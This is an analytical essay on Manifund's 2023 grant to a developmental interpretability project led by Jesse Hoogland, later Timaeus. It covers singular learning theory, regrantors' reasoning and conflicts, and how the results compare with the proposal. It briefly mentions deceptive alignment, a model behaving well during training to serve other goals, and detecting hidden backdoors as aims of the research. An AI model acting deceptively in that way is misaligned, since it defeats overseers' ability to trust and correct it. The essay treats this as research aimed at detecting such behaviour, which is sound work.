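# Manifund's 2023 grant for developmental interpretability and the rise of Timaeus

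## What did the 2023 project set out to discover?

In August 2023, four people with grant budgets on the funding platform Manifund gave $143,200 to "Scoping Developmental Interpretability", a six-month research project that Jesse Hoogland led with Stan van Wingerden, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Daniel Murfet. The team later founded the research organisation Timaeus. In June 2026, Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to form the nonprofit Resolution, which now holds a $160 million grant. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) argues that the $143,200 grant could be the best AI safety grant of 2023, judged by the funding that followed.

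AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and alignment is the part of it that tries to make them pursue what people intend. Much alignment work relies on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Training adjusts a network's many parameters, or weights, until its error on the training data (the loss) is low, but nobody knows quite how the resulting network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually look for parts with identifiable jobs in a finished network. The 2023 team wanted to watch the parts form during training, an approach called developmental interpretability, or DevInterp. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) took the name from developmental biology, which explains an organism through the steps by which it develops from an embryo.

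### How regranting works

Manifund is the charitable arm of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. In 2023 it opened a "regranting" programme on a model the FTX Future Fund had pioneered. A donor gives money to Manifund and divides it among "regrantors", people the donor trusts. Each regrantor spends a budget at their own discretion and publishes the reasons for every grant. Manifund announced 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. It had about $2 million to give away over six months, most of it from one anonymous donor.

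A regrantor could approach someone with an offer, or an applicant could post a proposal on Manifund's site and hope a regrantor took an interest. Either way, one regrantor could decide alone. Manifund's staff checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission, then released the money. They expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. Manifund (2025) later reported that the fastest grants took under a week from recommendation to bank account.

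Manifund sent people with sensitive projects to other funders. It published the recipient's name, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's write-up online, so anybody can now check what Hoogland's team promised.

This was a big grant by the programme's standards. Manifund thought it could best serve requests of $1,000 to $200,000, and the DevInterp grant was about 7% of the $2.012 million in grants it paid out in 2023. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) names Evan Hubinger as the main funder and Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd as additional funders.

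### Singular learning theory and the coefficient λ

The mathematics behind the project is singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his students and collaborators have developed over about twenty years. A Bayesian learner starts with some probability on every possible setting of the parameters. As data come in, it shifts probability towards the settings that fit the data well, but it never settles on a single one. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

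Classical statistics describes this process for "regular" models. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), a model is regular if no two parameter settings produce the same behaviour and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. The matrix records how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in the parameters, and being positive definite means that every small change makes some difference. In a regular model, the posterior is a bell curve that narrows around the best setting without abrupt changes.

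A model that breaks either condition is singular, and neural networks break them easily. If you double the weights going into a ReLU neuron, a common type, and halve the weights going out, the network computes exactly what it did before. In Filan's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet calls such symmetries boring because they come with the architecture. The interesting fact is that different solutions to the same problem can differ in how many ways their parameters can change without changing the network's behaviour.

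The learning coefficient, λ, measures that slack. In Murfet's example, the loss near some solution looks like a sum of ten squares, x₁² + … + x₁₀². Any move away from the solution raises the loss, and λ is half the number of squares, so 5. If only eight of the ten variables appear in the sum, the other two can take any value without changing the loss, and λ falls to 4. For a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so it only reflects the parameter count. For a singular model, λ can be lower, and it can differ from one solution to the next. The value of λ near a particular parameter setting is therefore called the *local* learning coefficient (LLC), and a lower LLC means a simpler solution.

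Most losses are not sums of squares, so the general definition of λ uses volume, meaning how much of the nearby parameter space has a loss within a small tolerance ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Lau and colleagues compare the loss w₁² + w₂², for which λ is 1, with w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is 1/4. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first volume shrinks 10,000-fold and the second only tenfold. A solution with low λ takes up a large volume, so a rough description is enough to specify it. λ is about the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

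λ can't be calculated exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it. Lau and colleagues start from a trained network, perturb its parameters with noisy training steps while a penalty keeps them near their starting point, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is that rise multiplied by n/log n, where n is the number of data points. If the perturbations barely raise the loss, the LLC is low. Murfet told Filan that he was initially "extremely pessimistic" that anyone would do this for a network with a hundred million parameters.

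### A worked example of the free energy formula

What gives λ its importance is Watanabe's free energy formula. The free energy F of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the weight that the data and the learner's starting assumptions together give to that region. The lower F is, the bigger the region's share of the posterior. To a good approximation when n is large,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

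where n is the number of data points, L is the loss of the best setting in the region and log is the natural logarithm. The first term is a charge for errors, and it grows in step with the data. The second is a charge for complexity, which grows far more slowly.

Suppose a network could solve its task in two ways. Solution A is crude and simple, with a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10. Solution B is more accurate and more complex, with a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50.

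| Data points (n) | F for A | F for B | Larger posterior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,361 | A |
| 42,600 | 4,367 | 4,367 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,576 | B |

B's extra accuracy outweighs its complexity only when n, the amount of data, is large enough. The balance shifts because n grows, while A and B stay the same.

The switch is also abrupt, because posterior shares depend exponentially on F. On these figures, B holds about 2% of the probability when n is 1% below the crossing point and about 98% when n is 1% above it. This calculation treats A and B as the only candidates and ignores the smaller terms that the formula leaves out. As n grows, a singular model's posterior can stay concentrated on one kind of solution for a long time and then jump to another, whereas a regular model's posterior narrows around one answer.

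The dropped terms are a weakness. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) points out that the formula holds in the limit of large n, whereas any switch happens at a finite n. Theory alone may not settle whether the approximation is good enough there, so it has to be tested empirically.

### From Bayesian jumps to ordinary training

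Physicists call a sudden reorganisation of this kind, such as water freezing, a phase transition. By 2023 several groups had reported what looked like similar changes in neural networks during training. The loss would plateau and then drop, and a new structure or skill would appear at about the same time. Hoogland and colleagues listed examples from language models, image learning and the chess program AlphaZero. In their proposal they defined a "phase transition" as a relatively sudden change in a network's internal structure during training, and they conjectured that most of the changes called phase transitions were also phase transitions in Watanabe's sense.

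If so, researchers could break a network's history into a series of transitions and interpret each one, which should be easier than interpreting the finished network all at once. They could use the LLC to find the transitions, since a jump from a simple solution to a complex one should appear as a jump in λ. Hoogland and colleagues hoped to tell safety evaluators when and where in a network to look, and ideally to let developers halt training when something like deceptiveness began to form. Commenting on the post, johnswentworth thought they had undersold the idea, because change between transitions is gradual and can be extrapolated, so the transitions are exactly where a safety team would be surprised.

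All of this assumes that the free energy formula, which describes Bayesian learning, is also relevant to how large networks are trained. Nobody trains them by Bayesian learning. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), keeps a single parameter setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss on a small batch of data, so there is no posterior that could jump. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that one training run resembles an individual particle, and that physics has no phase transitions of individual particles. They argued that the two processes are still connected because the geometry of the loss over parameter space shapes both.

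That is a reason to expect some connection, but it is far from a proof. Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of transition have no *necessary* relation. When two solutions lie far apart or a high loss barrier separates them, the posterior can jump from one to the other while SGD stays at the first. Murfet told Filan that the step from one kind of transition to the other was not rigorously justified. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, later reviewed the agenda post and admired it, but listed the relation between Bayesian inference and SGD as one of two pieces missing from the theory.

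Mathematicians have since narrowed the gap but not closed it. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that late in training, with reasonable settings, SGD hovers around a solution in a pattern close to a Bayesian posterior modified to account for where SGD can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) still finds little reason in advance to expect methods like SGD to favour singular solutions, but notes growing experimental evidence that they do. The conjecture had much less support in 2023, and testing it was a large part of the work the team sought funding for.

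### The six-month plan

The Manifund proposal covered the first phase of the agenda, which Hoogland and colleagues labelled "sanity checks". This phase was meant to test whether DevInterp was viable at all. The team claimed that networks learn enough through phase transitions to make transitions a sensible way to organise the subject, but not that they learn everything this way.

The first task was to finish an analysis of the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2022. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The toy model compresses a list of inputs through a narrower layer and then reconstructs it. With six inputs and a two-dimensional layer, researchers can draw the weights as arrows on a page, where they form polygons, and the loss drops as one arrangement changes into another. The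 model is small enough for researchers to work out much of the theory by hand and compare it with what SGD does. Hoogland and colleagues said they had already checked the link between training and Bayesian transitions this way, though the work was preliminary.

The next step was to apply the same analysis to induction heads, which are much harder to study because they occur in real language models. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Olsson and colleagues had described in 2022 how these heads form during training.

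The third task was the broad one. In a range of models that were already known to contain identifiable structure, the team would:

- look for transitions using the loss, the learning coefficient and a second SLT quantity, the singular fluctuation;
- sort the weights at each transition into "state" and "control" variables, roughly those that take on new values and those that drive the change;
- apply mechanistic interpretability at the transitions, and compare the findings with the structures present at the end of training.

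Last, the team planned to confidentially assess capability risk, the danger that a better understanding of training would help people build more powerful AI faster, and the plan included a fellowship for this work. The team rated the risk "quite low for the next year", was less sure about the longer term, and declined to say publicly how it might arise.

The team would deliver its results as papers for conferences or journals. But as Richardson describes the grant, the goal was to find out whether the agenda was worth pursuing, and a clear "no" would have counted as success. Hoogland and colleagues had described four ways the answer could be no. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure forming gradually. They might be so frequent that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest. Each might involve most of the network, so that interpreting a transition was as hard as interpreting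 the whole. Or the structures might form in transitions but not be enough to explain the finished model.

These are good tests to name in advance, but none had a numerical threshold, and what counts as "enough" structure is a judgement call. The proposal also leaned towards a positive answer. In one place it offered a clear idea of whether DevInterp "has legs", but in another it expected enough evidence "to confirm that DevInterp is a viable research program". It also predicted concrete new alignment techniques within two years, and a place for DevInterp among the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years.

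### The team and its other applications

Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, first sketched the link between SLT and mechanistic interpretability. He had published dozens of papers in algebraic geometry, mathematical physics and neighbouring fields, and had founded metauni, an online learning community where his plan developed over hundreds of seminars. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel introduced SLT to alignment researchers through a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The team and van Wingerden ran the 2023 Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, which drew about 140 people online and 40 in person and produced more than 30 hours of recorded lectures. The agenda post of 12 July 2023 grew out of that meeting.

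The team had shown that it could explain a difficult theory and gather people around it. It had much less experimental work on neural networks to show, and the six-month project was meant to provide it. The team wrote in its proposal, "This agenda and its impact would not exist without us," which was a fair claim, judging by who had done the work until then.

The team had also sent broader versions of the request to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It had not yet secured any funding when it posted the proposal on Manifund.

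## Why did the regrantors say yes, and what did they doubt?

According to *What happened to impact markets*, Rachel Weinberg coded the first version of Manifund's site. She was the first to act when the team posted its proposal in July 2023, and she considered raising the money through a "dominance assurance contract".

Kickstarter is a familiar example of an assurance contract. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) describes the general idea as coordinating people who will all do something if enough others agree to do it too. If the pledges fall short of the target, nobody pays, so no donor loses money on a project that raises too little to start. But donors can still hold back and hope that others will pledge. The "dominance" version, which economists usually call a dominant assurance contract, addresses this by having the organiser return every pledge with a bonus if the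 campaign fails. With a 10% bonus, a donor who pledges $10,000 gets either the research she wanted or $11,000 back.

Weinberg offered a 10% match instead, which is simpler. She would have paid a failure bonus only if too few people gave, whereas the cost of a match rises with donations. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, took up the offer, and the project had $112,000 by about the start of August.

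*Why self fund your regranting*, Manifund's 2026 pitch to donors, tells the story in a different order. In it, Hubinger funds the project first, and Weinberg and Ryan Kidd add money because he has endorsed it. Kidd's comments from the time support this account of his decision. The account of Weinberg's decision leaves out the offer that Hubinger accepted, though she could still have paid after he did.

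The four regrants came to $143,200, and other donations brought the project's total to $144,650.

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hubinger and Weinberg together | $113,200 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | $10,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | $20,000 |
| Others | $1,450 |

The top figure is the $143,200 total minus the other two regrants. If Weinberg added exactly 10% to Hubinger's money, he gave about $103,000 and she gave about $10,000. If she also added 10% to Abramovitch's and Kidd's regrants, he gave closer to $100,000 and she gave closer to $13,000. Either way, Hubinger supplied around 70% of the total, so his reasons matter more than anyone else's.

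### What Hubinger knew

Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in the winter 2022–23 round of MATS, a programme that places newcomers to alignment research with established researchers. Richardson calls this the "sweet spot for regranting". Donors can learn from public sources that Hubinger does good work, but not which of the people Hubinger has worked with are worth backing. A regranting budget lets Hubinger use what he knows about those people on the donors' behalf.

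It's a good argument, with a drawback that Richardson doesn't discuss. A mentor sees how someone handles an objection or a dead end, and a written proposal shows very little of that. But a mentor also has reasons to want a former student to do well, and he doesn't know the other applicants nearly as well. An outside donor can't easily tell how much of his enthusiasm comes from what he has seen of the student's work and how much from wanting the student to succeed.

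Writing about a different grant, Richardson says he would have been happier if several regrantors had backed it, as they did with Timaeus, because that would have meant several experts thought it worth funding. But the four regrantors' opinions of Timaeus weren't fully independent. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, knew Hoogland from the same programme as Hubinger did, and he cited Hubinger's endorsement and regrant among his own reasons. Abramovitch's judgment seems more independent, since his write-up doesn't mention Hubinger.

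### Abramovitch's $10,000

Abramovitch ran a crypto trading fund and had earlier been a professional poker player and a chemistry PhD student. On his profile, he calls himself "a very good judge of people" and says he will fund a smart, capable person in his network even when he can't properly assess the research.

He followed that policy here. He thought Hoogland was great at explaining his ideas and van Wingerden was very smart, and he was excited about bringing Murfet into the field. The researchers also cost less than most. He saw value in having a range of approaches to interpretability, and he expected a great deal of existing knowledge from physics and chemistry to carry over if SLT turned out to have merit. He also hoped the project would lead to a company or a nonprofit, as it later did.

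He had two reservations. He didn't know whether SLT had merit and was "not equipped to judge", and the team didn't seem to have thought through where it would go if the project succeeded. The second criticism is fair, since the proposal's predictions ran well beyond its six-month plan.

Abramovitch's $10,000 regrant to DevInterp suggests moderate enthusiasm, since he had recently given $25,000, half of his initial budget, to Joseph Bloom, an independent interpretability researcher. He said he wanted to keep some money for two more grants and to get the DevInterp team past a $125,000 threshold. The second reason implies that he gave before Kidd, whose $20,000 would already have taken the total past that threshold.

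Abramovitch disclosed that he might hire van Wingerden as a consultant for his business. He pointed out that the grant probably worked against his own interests, presumably because it would leave van Wingerden less time for consulting.

### Kidd's half a paper

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) dates the whole $143,000 to August 2023, but Kidd's share must have come later. Kidd mentions recently meeting Murfet at EAGxAustralia, held that September, and credits Hoogland with launching Timaeus, a name that doesn't appear in the July proposal. He also describes SFF as reluctant or slow, so he was probably writing before news of its $500,000 grant to the team. These details suggest September or October, which fits Richardson's dating of the regrant to late 2023.

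Kidd gave $20,000, his first regrant and 40% of his $50,000 budget. He argued only briefly for the research itself, calling DevInterp potentially promising and relatively underexplored. He hoped it would complement other kinds of interpretability and eventually help people predict and steer dangerous capabilities. The two he named were learned optimisation, in which a network comes to pursue goals of its own, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal.

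Kidd said much more about the people. He thought Hoogland had done impressive research and responded well to criticism as a MATS scholar, and had since shown initiative by organising the SLT summits. In his view, Murfet presented his work well and was determined to build Australia's first dedicated academic AI safety lab. Kidd, who is Australian, thought the country had produced many top researchers but had no organisation for them to work in.

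Kidd had also noticed through MATS that many former physicists and mathematicians cared about AI safety but had no obvious way to apply their skills to it. He thought DevInterp could give them one, with Hoogland, a former physicist, and Murfet, an algebraic geometer, as the first examples. This reason to fund the project didn't depend entirely on SLT being right, because some of the people the theory attracted might stay in AI safety even if it disappointed.

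Hoogland and Murfet had told Kidd that they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and SFF seemed to him more reluctant, or at least slower, than Manifund and Lightspeed. He thought $20,000 would make founding an organisation less stressful and let the team do more exploratory research early, when it would help show whether SLT was useful for safety.

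Kidd also had doubts. He had read several of the team's posts and watched several of its talks, but still felt that he didn't "entirely grasp the research direction". He could have spent longer on it, but he was already confident enough for a grant of this size. His other doubts were that Hoogland was relatively young to run a research organisation, that Murfet was relatively new to AI safety, and that the University of Melbourne might be an unsupportive home for the group. On the last point, he noted that Timaeus planned to be partly remote and that several existing charities could host its researchers.

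He chose $20,000 because Hoogland had told him one paper cost about $40,000, roughly a research assistant's salary for a year. He invited other regrantors to fund the other half. At that price, the four regrants together would fund between three and four papers.

Kidd declared that Hoogland had been a scholar in MATS, the programme Kidd co-leads, but he didn't think this was a conflict of interest. He was stricter when he later gave $15,000 to Catalyze, an incubator for AI safety organisations. There he listed among his conflicts that many participants would probably be MATS alumni, and that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve. The same reasoning applies to Timaeus, which Hoogland co-founded.

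### Who examined the theory?

The most probing comments on SLT came from a regrantor who didn't fund the 2023 project. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, gave $10,530 that year to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts for an introductory literature review of the subject. In his write-up, Gleave argued that the field needs a replacement for traditional statistical learning theory, which makes predictions about deep networks that experiments contradict, and that SLT might be one.

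Gleave wasn't sure that SLT would be that something. He wrote that "grandiose theories" appear now and again and rarely work out. His example was the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation that treats a very wide network as a much simpler kind of model. It had been fashionable the year before, and Gleave later said it hadn't explained very much. SLT had also existed for decades, and he thought people should wonder why machine learning researchers had only just taken it up.

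Gleave thought that if the theory did explain neural networks, it would probably make AI safer, because engineers can get a system to work most of the time by trial and error but need theory to give strong guarantees. Understanding should therefore help people building reliable systems more than it helps everyone else. But it would still help both groups, and he saw a "non-trivial backfire risk". He said explicitly that his grant was not an endorsement of SLT.

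Neither Kidd nor Abramovitch listed that risk among their reservations about DevInterp, even though the team had raised it in its own proposal. Neither asked what result would make the team give up. They could have raised both points without knowing any algebraic geometry.

The regrantors' approach to the mathematics is easier to defend. The project was a test of viability, so a funder couldn't expect to know the answer in advance. A part-time regrantor with $20,000 to give can't reasonably spend months learning Watanabe's theory first. It made sense to ask whether the team would do the work competently and whether anyone else was doing it, and Kidd and Abramovitch had decent evidence on both. But this approach relies heavily on the team's honesty, because funders who can't assess a theory depend on its supporters to tell them when it has failed.

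Manifund still hasn't judged the project's technical merits itself. Richardson liked the project because it was novel, carefully thought out and "big if true", but said he wasn't well placed to judge its chances of success himself.

### The 2024 request

In mid-2024 Timaeus returned with a much larger proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. It asked for $670,000 over eight months to apply the LLC to practical problems, such as detecting hidden backdoors in a model and measuring how deep safety training goes. The budget included $355,000 for researchers and research assistants, $145,000 for the core team and support staff, and $55,000 for computing, with the rest for travel, administration and a reserve.

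The request raised $80,680, or 12% of the target, and $50,000 of that came from Gleave. Timaeus no longer had an obvious funding gap for regrantors to fill. It reported securing $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF and two other funders, enough to last until January 2025. Abramovitch had already decided, when he heard about the SFF grant, not to give Timaeus more Manifund money for the time being.

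Gleave based his support on the team's first year, in which it had quickly put together a strong group that worked well together and produced substantial research and outreach. He also gave the team some credit for popularizing the study of networks throughout training, noting that the interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open research group, had started similar work.

Gleave's view of the theory had barely changed. He still didn't understand SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable, hadn't had time to evaluate it in depth, and asked others not to defer to him on the research. He brought up the neural tangent kernel again and said he would want more evidence than usual before believing in a theory of this type. The second grant, like the first, relied on the team's judgment. If SLT was a dead end, he expected Timaeus to notice eventually and move on to something more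 valuable.

By now the funder and recipient had closer ties. Gleave disclosed that he was an informal adviser to Timaeus and met team members about once a month, though he had no formal authority over it. Hoogland worked from FAR.Labs, a co-working space run by Gleave's organisation, FAR AI, which might earn a little extra rent if Timaeus grew. Farrugia-Roberts, whom Gleave had once supervised as an intern and whose literature review he had funded, had since joined Timaeus.

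Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant, calling Timaeus one of the projects that regrantors had been most excited about the year before. He thanked Gleave for the disclosure and said Manifund generally allows regrantors and donors to have conflicts of interest if they declare them. He added that Manifund would very likely support Gleave even if he wanted to make a regrant to his own organisation.

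In 2025 Richardson was less enthusiastic about that kind of grant. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had put $250,000 of his regranting budget into a publishing project at his own organisation. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, because a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's work could have given directly to the Center. Hubinger's regrant to a former student avoids this objection, because Timaeus didn't exist yet in July 2023 and a donor who trusted Hubinger would have had no particular reason to have heard of Hoogland.

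## What did the research find, measured against the proposal?

In his closing update on Manifund, Hoogland called the 2023 project "a major success". He wrote that the main predictions of SLT and DevInterp had held up in several settings, and that the team was now confident both were useful for understanding deep learning. This was the team's assessment of its own work, but its proposal was specific enough for an outsider to check most of it.

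Hoogland could point to a paper for each of the first two tasks. The study by Chen and colleagues addressed the toy model of superposition. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), by Hoogland, George Wang and four colleagues, addressed induction heads. It first appeared as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

The team only partly finished the third task, the survey of diverse models. It had done some of the mechanistic analysis and was doing more, but hadn't yet sorted any weights into state and control variables. Hoogland expected to do the sorting within the following few months, but he doesn't return to it in his later updates on the follow-on project.

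Finally, Timaeus doesn't seem to have published any outcome of the capability risk assessment. The team had promised a confidential assessment, so donors can't tell from its silence whether anyone did the work. In his 2024 interview with Filan, Murfet publicly discussed whether SLT advances capabilities, and Timaeus committed in its mid-2024 proposal to assessing the risks project by project. Still, the team could have told donors whether it had done the first assessment without revealing the contents.

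### The toy model

Chen and colleagues proved that several of the regular polygons in the toy model are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero, and calculated the exact LLC (λ) of the most important ones. The pentagon, which leaves out one of the six inputs, has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, while the hexagon has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The hexagon's LLC is 1.5 higher because three parameters, two weights and a bias, can vary freely in the pentagon but not in the hexagon, and each adds 0.5.

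The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at a range of data sizes, using ten datasets at each size, and sorted the samples by shape. The switch came between 600 and 700, close to the prediction. They warned against reading much into the results below 400, where their sorting method became unreliable.

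But the conjecture behind DevInterp was about ordinary training, where the results were more mixed. Chen and colleagues ran SGD on 1,000 data points, starting near a four-sided arrangement so that transitions would be easy to see. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values they had calculated for the polygons, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss dropped. The team had hoped for this pattern, but the switch from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest one in the Bayesian experiment, never appeared in the SGD runs. It may be possible in SGD but very unlikely at any given step.

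Chen and colleagues therefore conjectured that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but that a Bayesian transition need not appear in training. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they had seen, and was inconclusive for those two. The direction from training to Bayesian is the more useful one for safety work, because the transitions that matter there happen in training.

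### Can anyone measure the LLC?

The rest of the programme depended on the LLC estimator. Lau and colleagues checked it on deep linear networks, the most realistic networks available for which mathematicians had already worked out the true value. These have many layers but no nonlinear steps, so the whole network only multiplies its input by a single matrix, though the geometry of its parameter space is still complicated. The estimates closely followed the true values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, even when SGD had found the solution.

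Lau and colleagues then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so the LLC revealed differences between the resulting networks that the loss didn't.

However, nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, so these estimates are useful only for comparing similar networks. Researchers have checked the estimator carefully on networks that have no practical use, but they can't verify its absolute values for other networks. Exact values are hard to get even for small nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for points that an earlier formula doesn't cover.

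### Two small transformers

Of the models studied, those in the third study were the most like the ones safety researchers worry about, though still very different from them. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues followed two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, through training. One was a language model with 3 million parameters. The other had 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. Both developed in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to the weights.

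The researchers used changes in the loss and the LLC to divide training into stages, then looked at what each network learned in each stage. Carroll, a co-author, summarised the finding as in-context learning emerging in "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". The method does not require knowing in advance what the network is learning.

In some stages, the loss hardly moved while the LLC fell substantially. The network was getting simpler without getting much better at its task, which someone watching only the loss would have missed. Murfet had predicted such stages in mid-2023 from the free energy formula, and the study found one in the language model and two in the regression model. This is probably the best evidence that SLT is relevant to real training, because the prediction came first and wasn't obvious.

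### Which of this did the grant pay for?

The grant probably paid for little of the first two papers. In its first progress update, in early 2024, Timaeus said the first two papers on its list, apparently these two, were mostly or entirely complete before it launched in October 2023. The first version of the LLC paper, by Edmund Lau, Susan Wei and Murfet, came out in August 2023, the month the grant began. The toy model study was under way by July, when the team mentioned preliminary results in its Manifund proposal.

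Chen and colleagues acknowledge an Australian government fellowship and a gift from Google, both to Wei, and thank Hoogland for his comments. They don't mention Manifund. Murfet was an author of both papers, so the 2023 team can fairly claim some of the credit for the results, but the donors have a much weaker claim.

Their money more plausibly supported the work that followed. Wang and Zach Furman, research assistants at Timaeus, became coauthors on later versions of the LLC paper, and Furman and Lau reported on estimation at larger scales in 2024. Timaeus also released a software package so that others could estimate the LLC. The money most plausibly supported the transformer study, for which Hoogland led the regression experiments, Wang led the language experiments, and Murfet supplied the original idea and coordinated the project. But Timaeus had other funders by then, and an outsider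 can't tell which of them paid for what.

### From transitions to stages

The 2023 proposal said there were empirical and theoretical reasons to believe that "phase transitions dominate the training process". By early 2024 Timaeus was instead claiming that learning in the two transformers was organised around discrete stages, which it called "developmental stages", a term borrowed from biology. It said the changes between stages were consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense, but not necessarily fast in terms of training steps. In mid-2024 Timaeus said that larger models "do not undergo the same kind of 'sharp' transitions as smaller models", though it maintained that the same theory applied to the stages.

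This changes the claim as well as the name. The team's 2023 definition required changes to be sudden, and a change that takes a large part of training doesn't fit it, whatever its Bayesian counterpart looks like. The transformer results lean towards one of the failures the team had named in advance, in which most structure forms gradually. The team had set no threshold for that failure, so it could revise the claim and still report success.

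I don't think the revision was a dodge, and the team was open about it.

Stages can still serve much of the purpose that the team intended for transitions, if they mark real changes in what the network computes. Defining stages by changes in the LLC risks circularity, because the LLC will then detect them by definition. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues avoided this by also checking what the networks could do in each stage. The team also scaled back its claim about coverage, saying only that "enough important structure" forms in stages to make the approach viable.

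Manifund said in 2025 that the project's insight about phase transitions had been validated. That's right for the toy model, except for the missing hexagon, but too generous for the transformers, where the team validated a later and weaker idea.

Vanessa Kosoy also doubted that phase transitions should be the central object of study. In her review of the agenda post by Hoogland and colleagues, she called DevInterp one of the most interesting alignment agendas and praised its balance of theory and experiment. But she would have put more weight on generalisation, meaning how a network behaves on data it hasn't seen, because alignment depends on good behaviour in new situations. She thought SLT still lacked a bridge between Bayesian learning and SGD, and an account of what makes neural networks different from other singular models. If someone supplied both, she expected SLT to become the theory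 for understanding deep learning.

### Does SLT explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that it doesn't. His example was a learning machine with 15 parameters that fits polynomials. It meets SLT's conditions, but its parameters can be arranged so that an implausible-looking polynomial has a lower LLC than a natural one, and the machine will then favour the implausible one. A low LLC means that a solution is simple for that particular machine, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it's simple in the sense people care about.

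Murfet largely agreed in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, but said the existing results were far from explaining why neural networks actually do generalise on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also conceded that some of the posts promoting SLT had given readers the wrong impression.

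Skalse made concessions too. He accepted that his polynomial machine was "pathological" and thought that a low LLC almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks, but he argued that this conclusion needs assumptions from outside SLT. Both men expected the theory to be useful for understanding phase transitions, so the objection weakens the general case for SLT more than it weakens the 2023 project. But by then Murfet was basing his case for the theory's value on transitions and emergent structure, and within months the team had to soften its claim about transitions.

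### The trouble with finite data

Dmitry Vaintrob, who had defended SLT against Skalse, later raised a more fundamental objection. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that the theory is exactly right for a fixed network as the amount of data goes to infinity. But real networks have a huge number of parameters, and in the worst case the data needed could grow exponentially with that number. The theory also requires exact singularities. If a direction in parameter space changes the loss even slightly, then with enough data it counts as an ordinary direction, and the prediction changes.

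Vaintrob gives two examples. In the first, a network learns modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A rival approach called mean field theory correctly predicts the network's free energy, which no singularity determines. In the second, a network approximates a large matrix as the product of two smaller ones. SLT works when some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, these values tend to shrink gradually, with no clear gap, and Vaintrob finds that the SLT prediction fails badly.

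Murfet replies to such objections that experiments have to settle whether the approximation works, as with similar approximations in physics and mathematics. He was pleasantly surprised by how well the formula did in the toy model with only hundreds of data points. That's a fair reply to the claim that SLT only works for enormous datasets, but it's less effective against Vaintrob, because 600 data points is plenty for a model with just 18 parameters.

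*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a post by an outsider who warns of their limited knowledge of the subject, suggests a possible solution for theorists to explore. It argues that large networks never get close to a true minimum, which makes the standard theory hard to apply. But the noise in SGD hides differences in loss below a certain size, so nearly flat directions are effectively flat for the optimiser. Arguments like SLT's could therefore apply long before training reaches a minimum. The post does not work this out in detail.

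Vaintrob's objection also doesn't invalidate most of the experiments. He admires Timaeus's results and thinks they show that quantities from statistical physics track what networks learn, but he doesn't think they confirm SLT. If he's right, the LLC estimator may be a good measure of something other than the theoretical LLC.

### What happened to the 2024 projects

Timaeus's 2024 follow-on proposal had four lines of research and raised only a small part of its target. Hoogland closed it with a final update for Timaeus in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped. He said Timaeus had not attempted all four lines because of the shortfall and changing research priorities.
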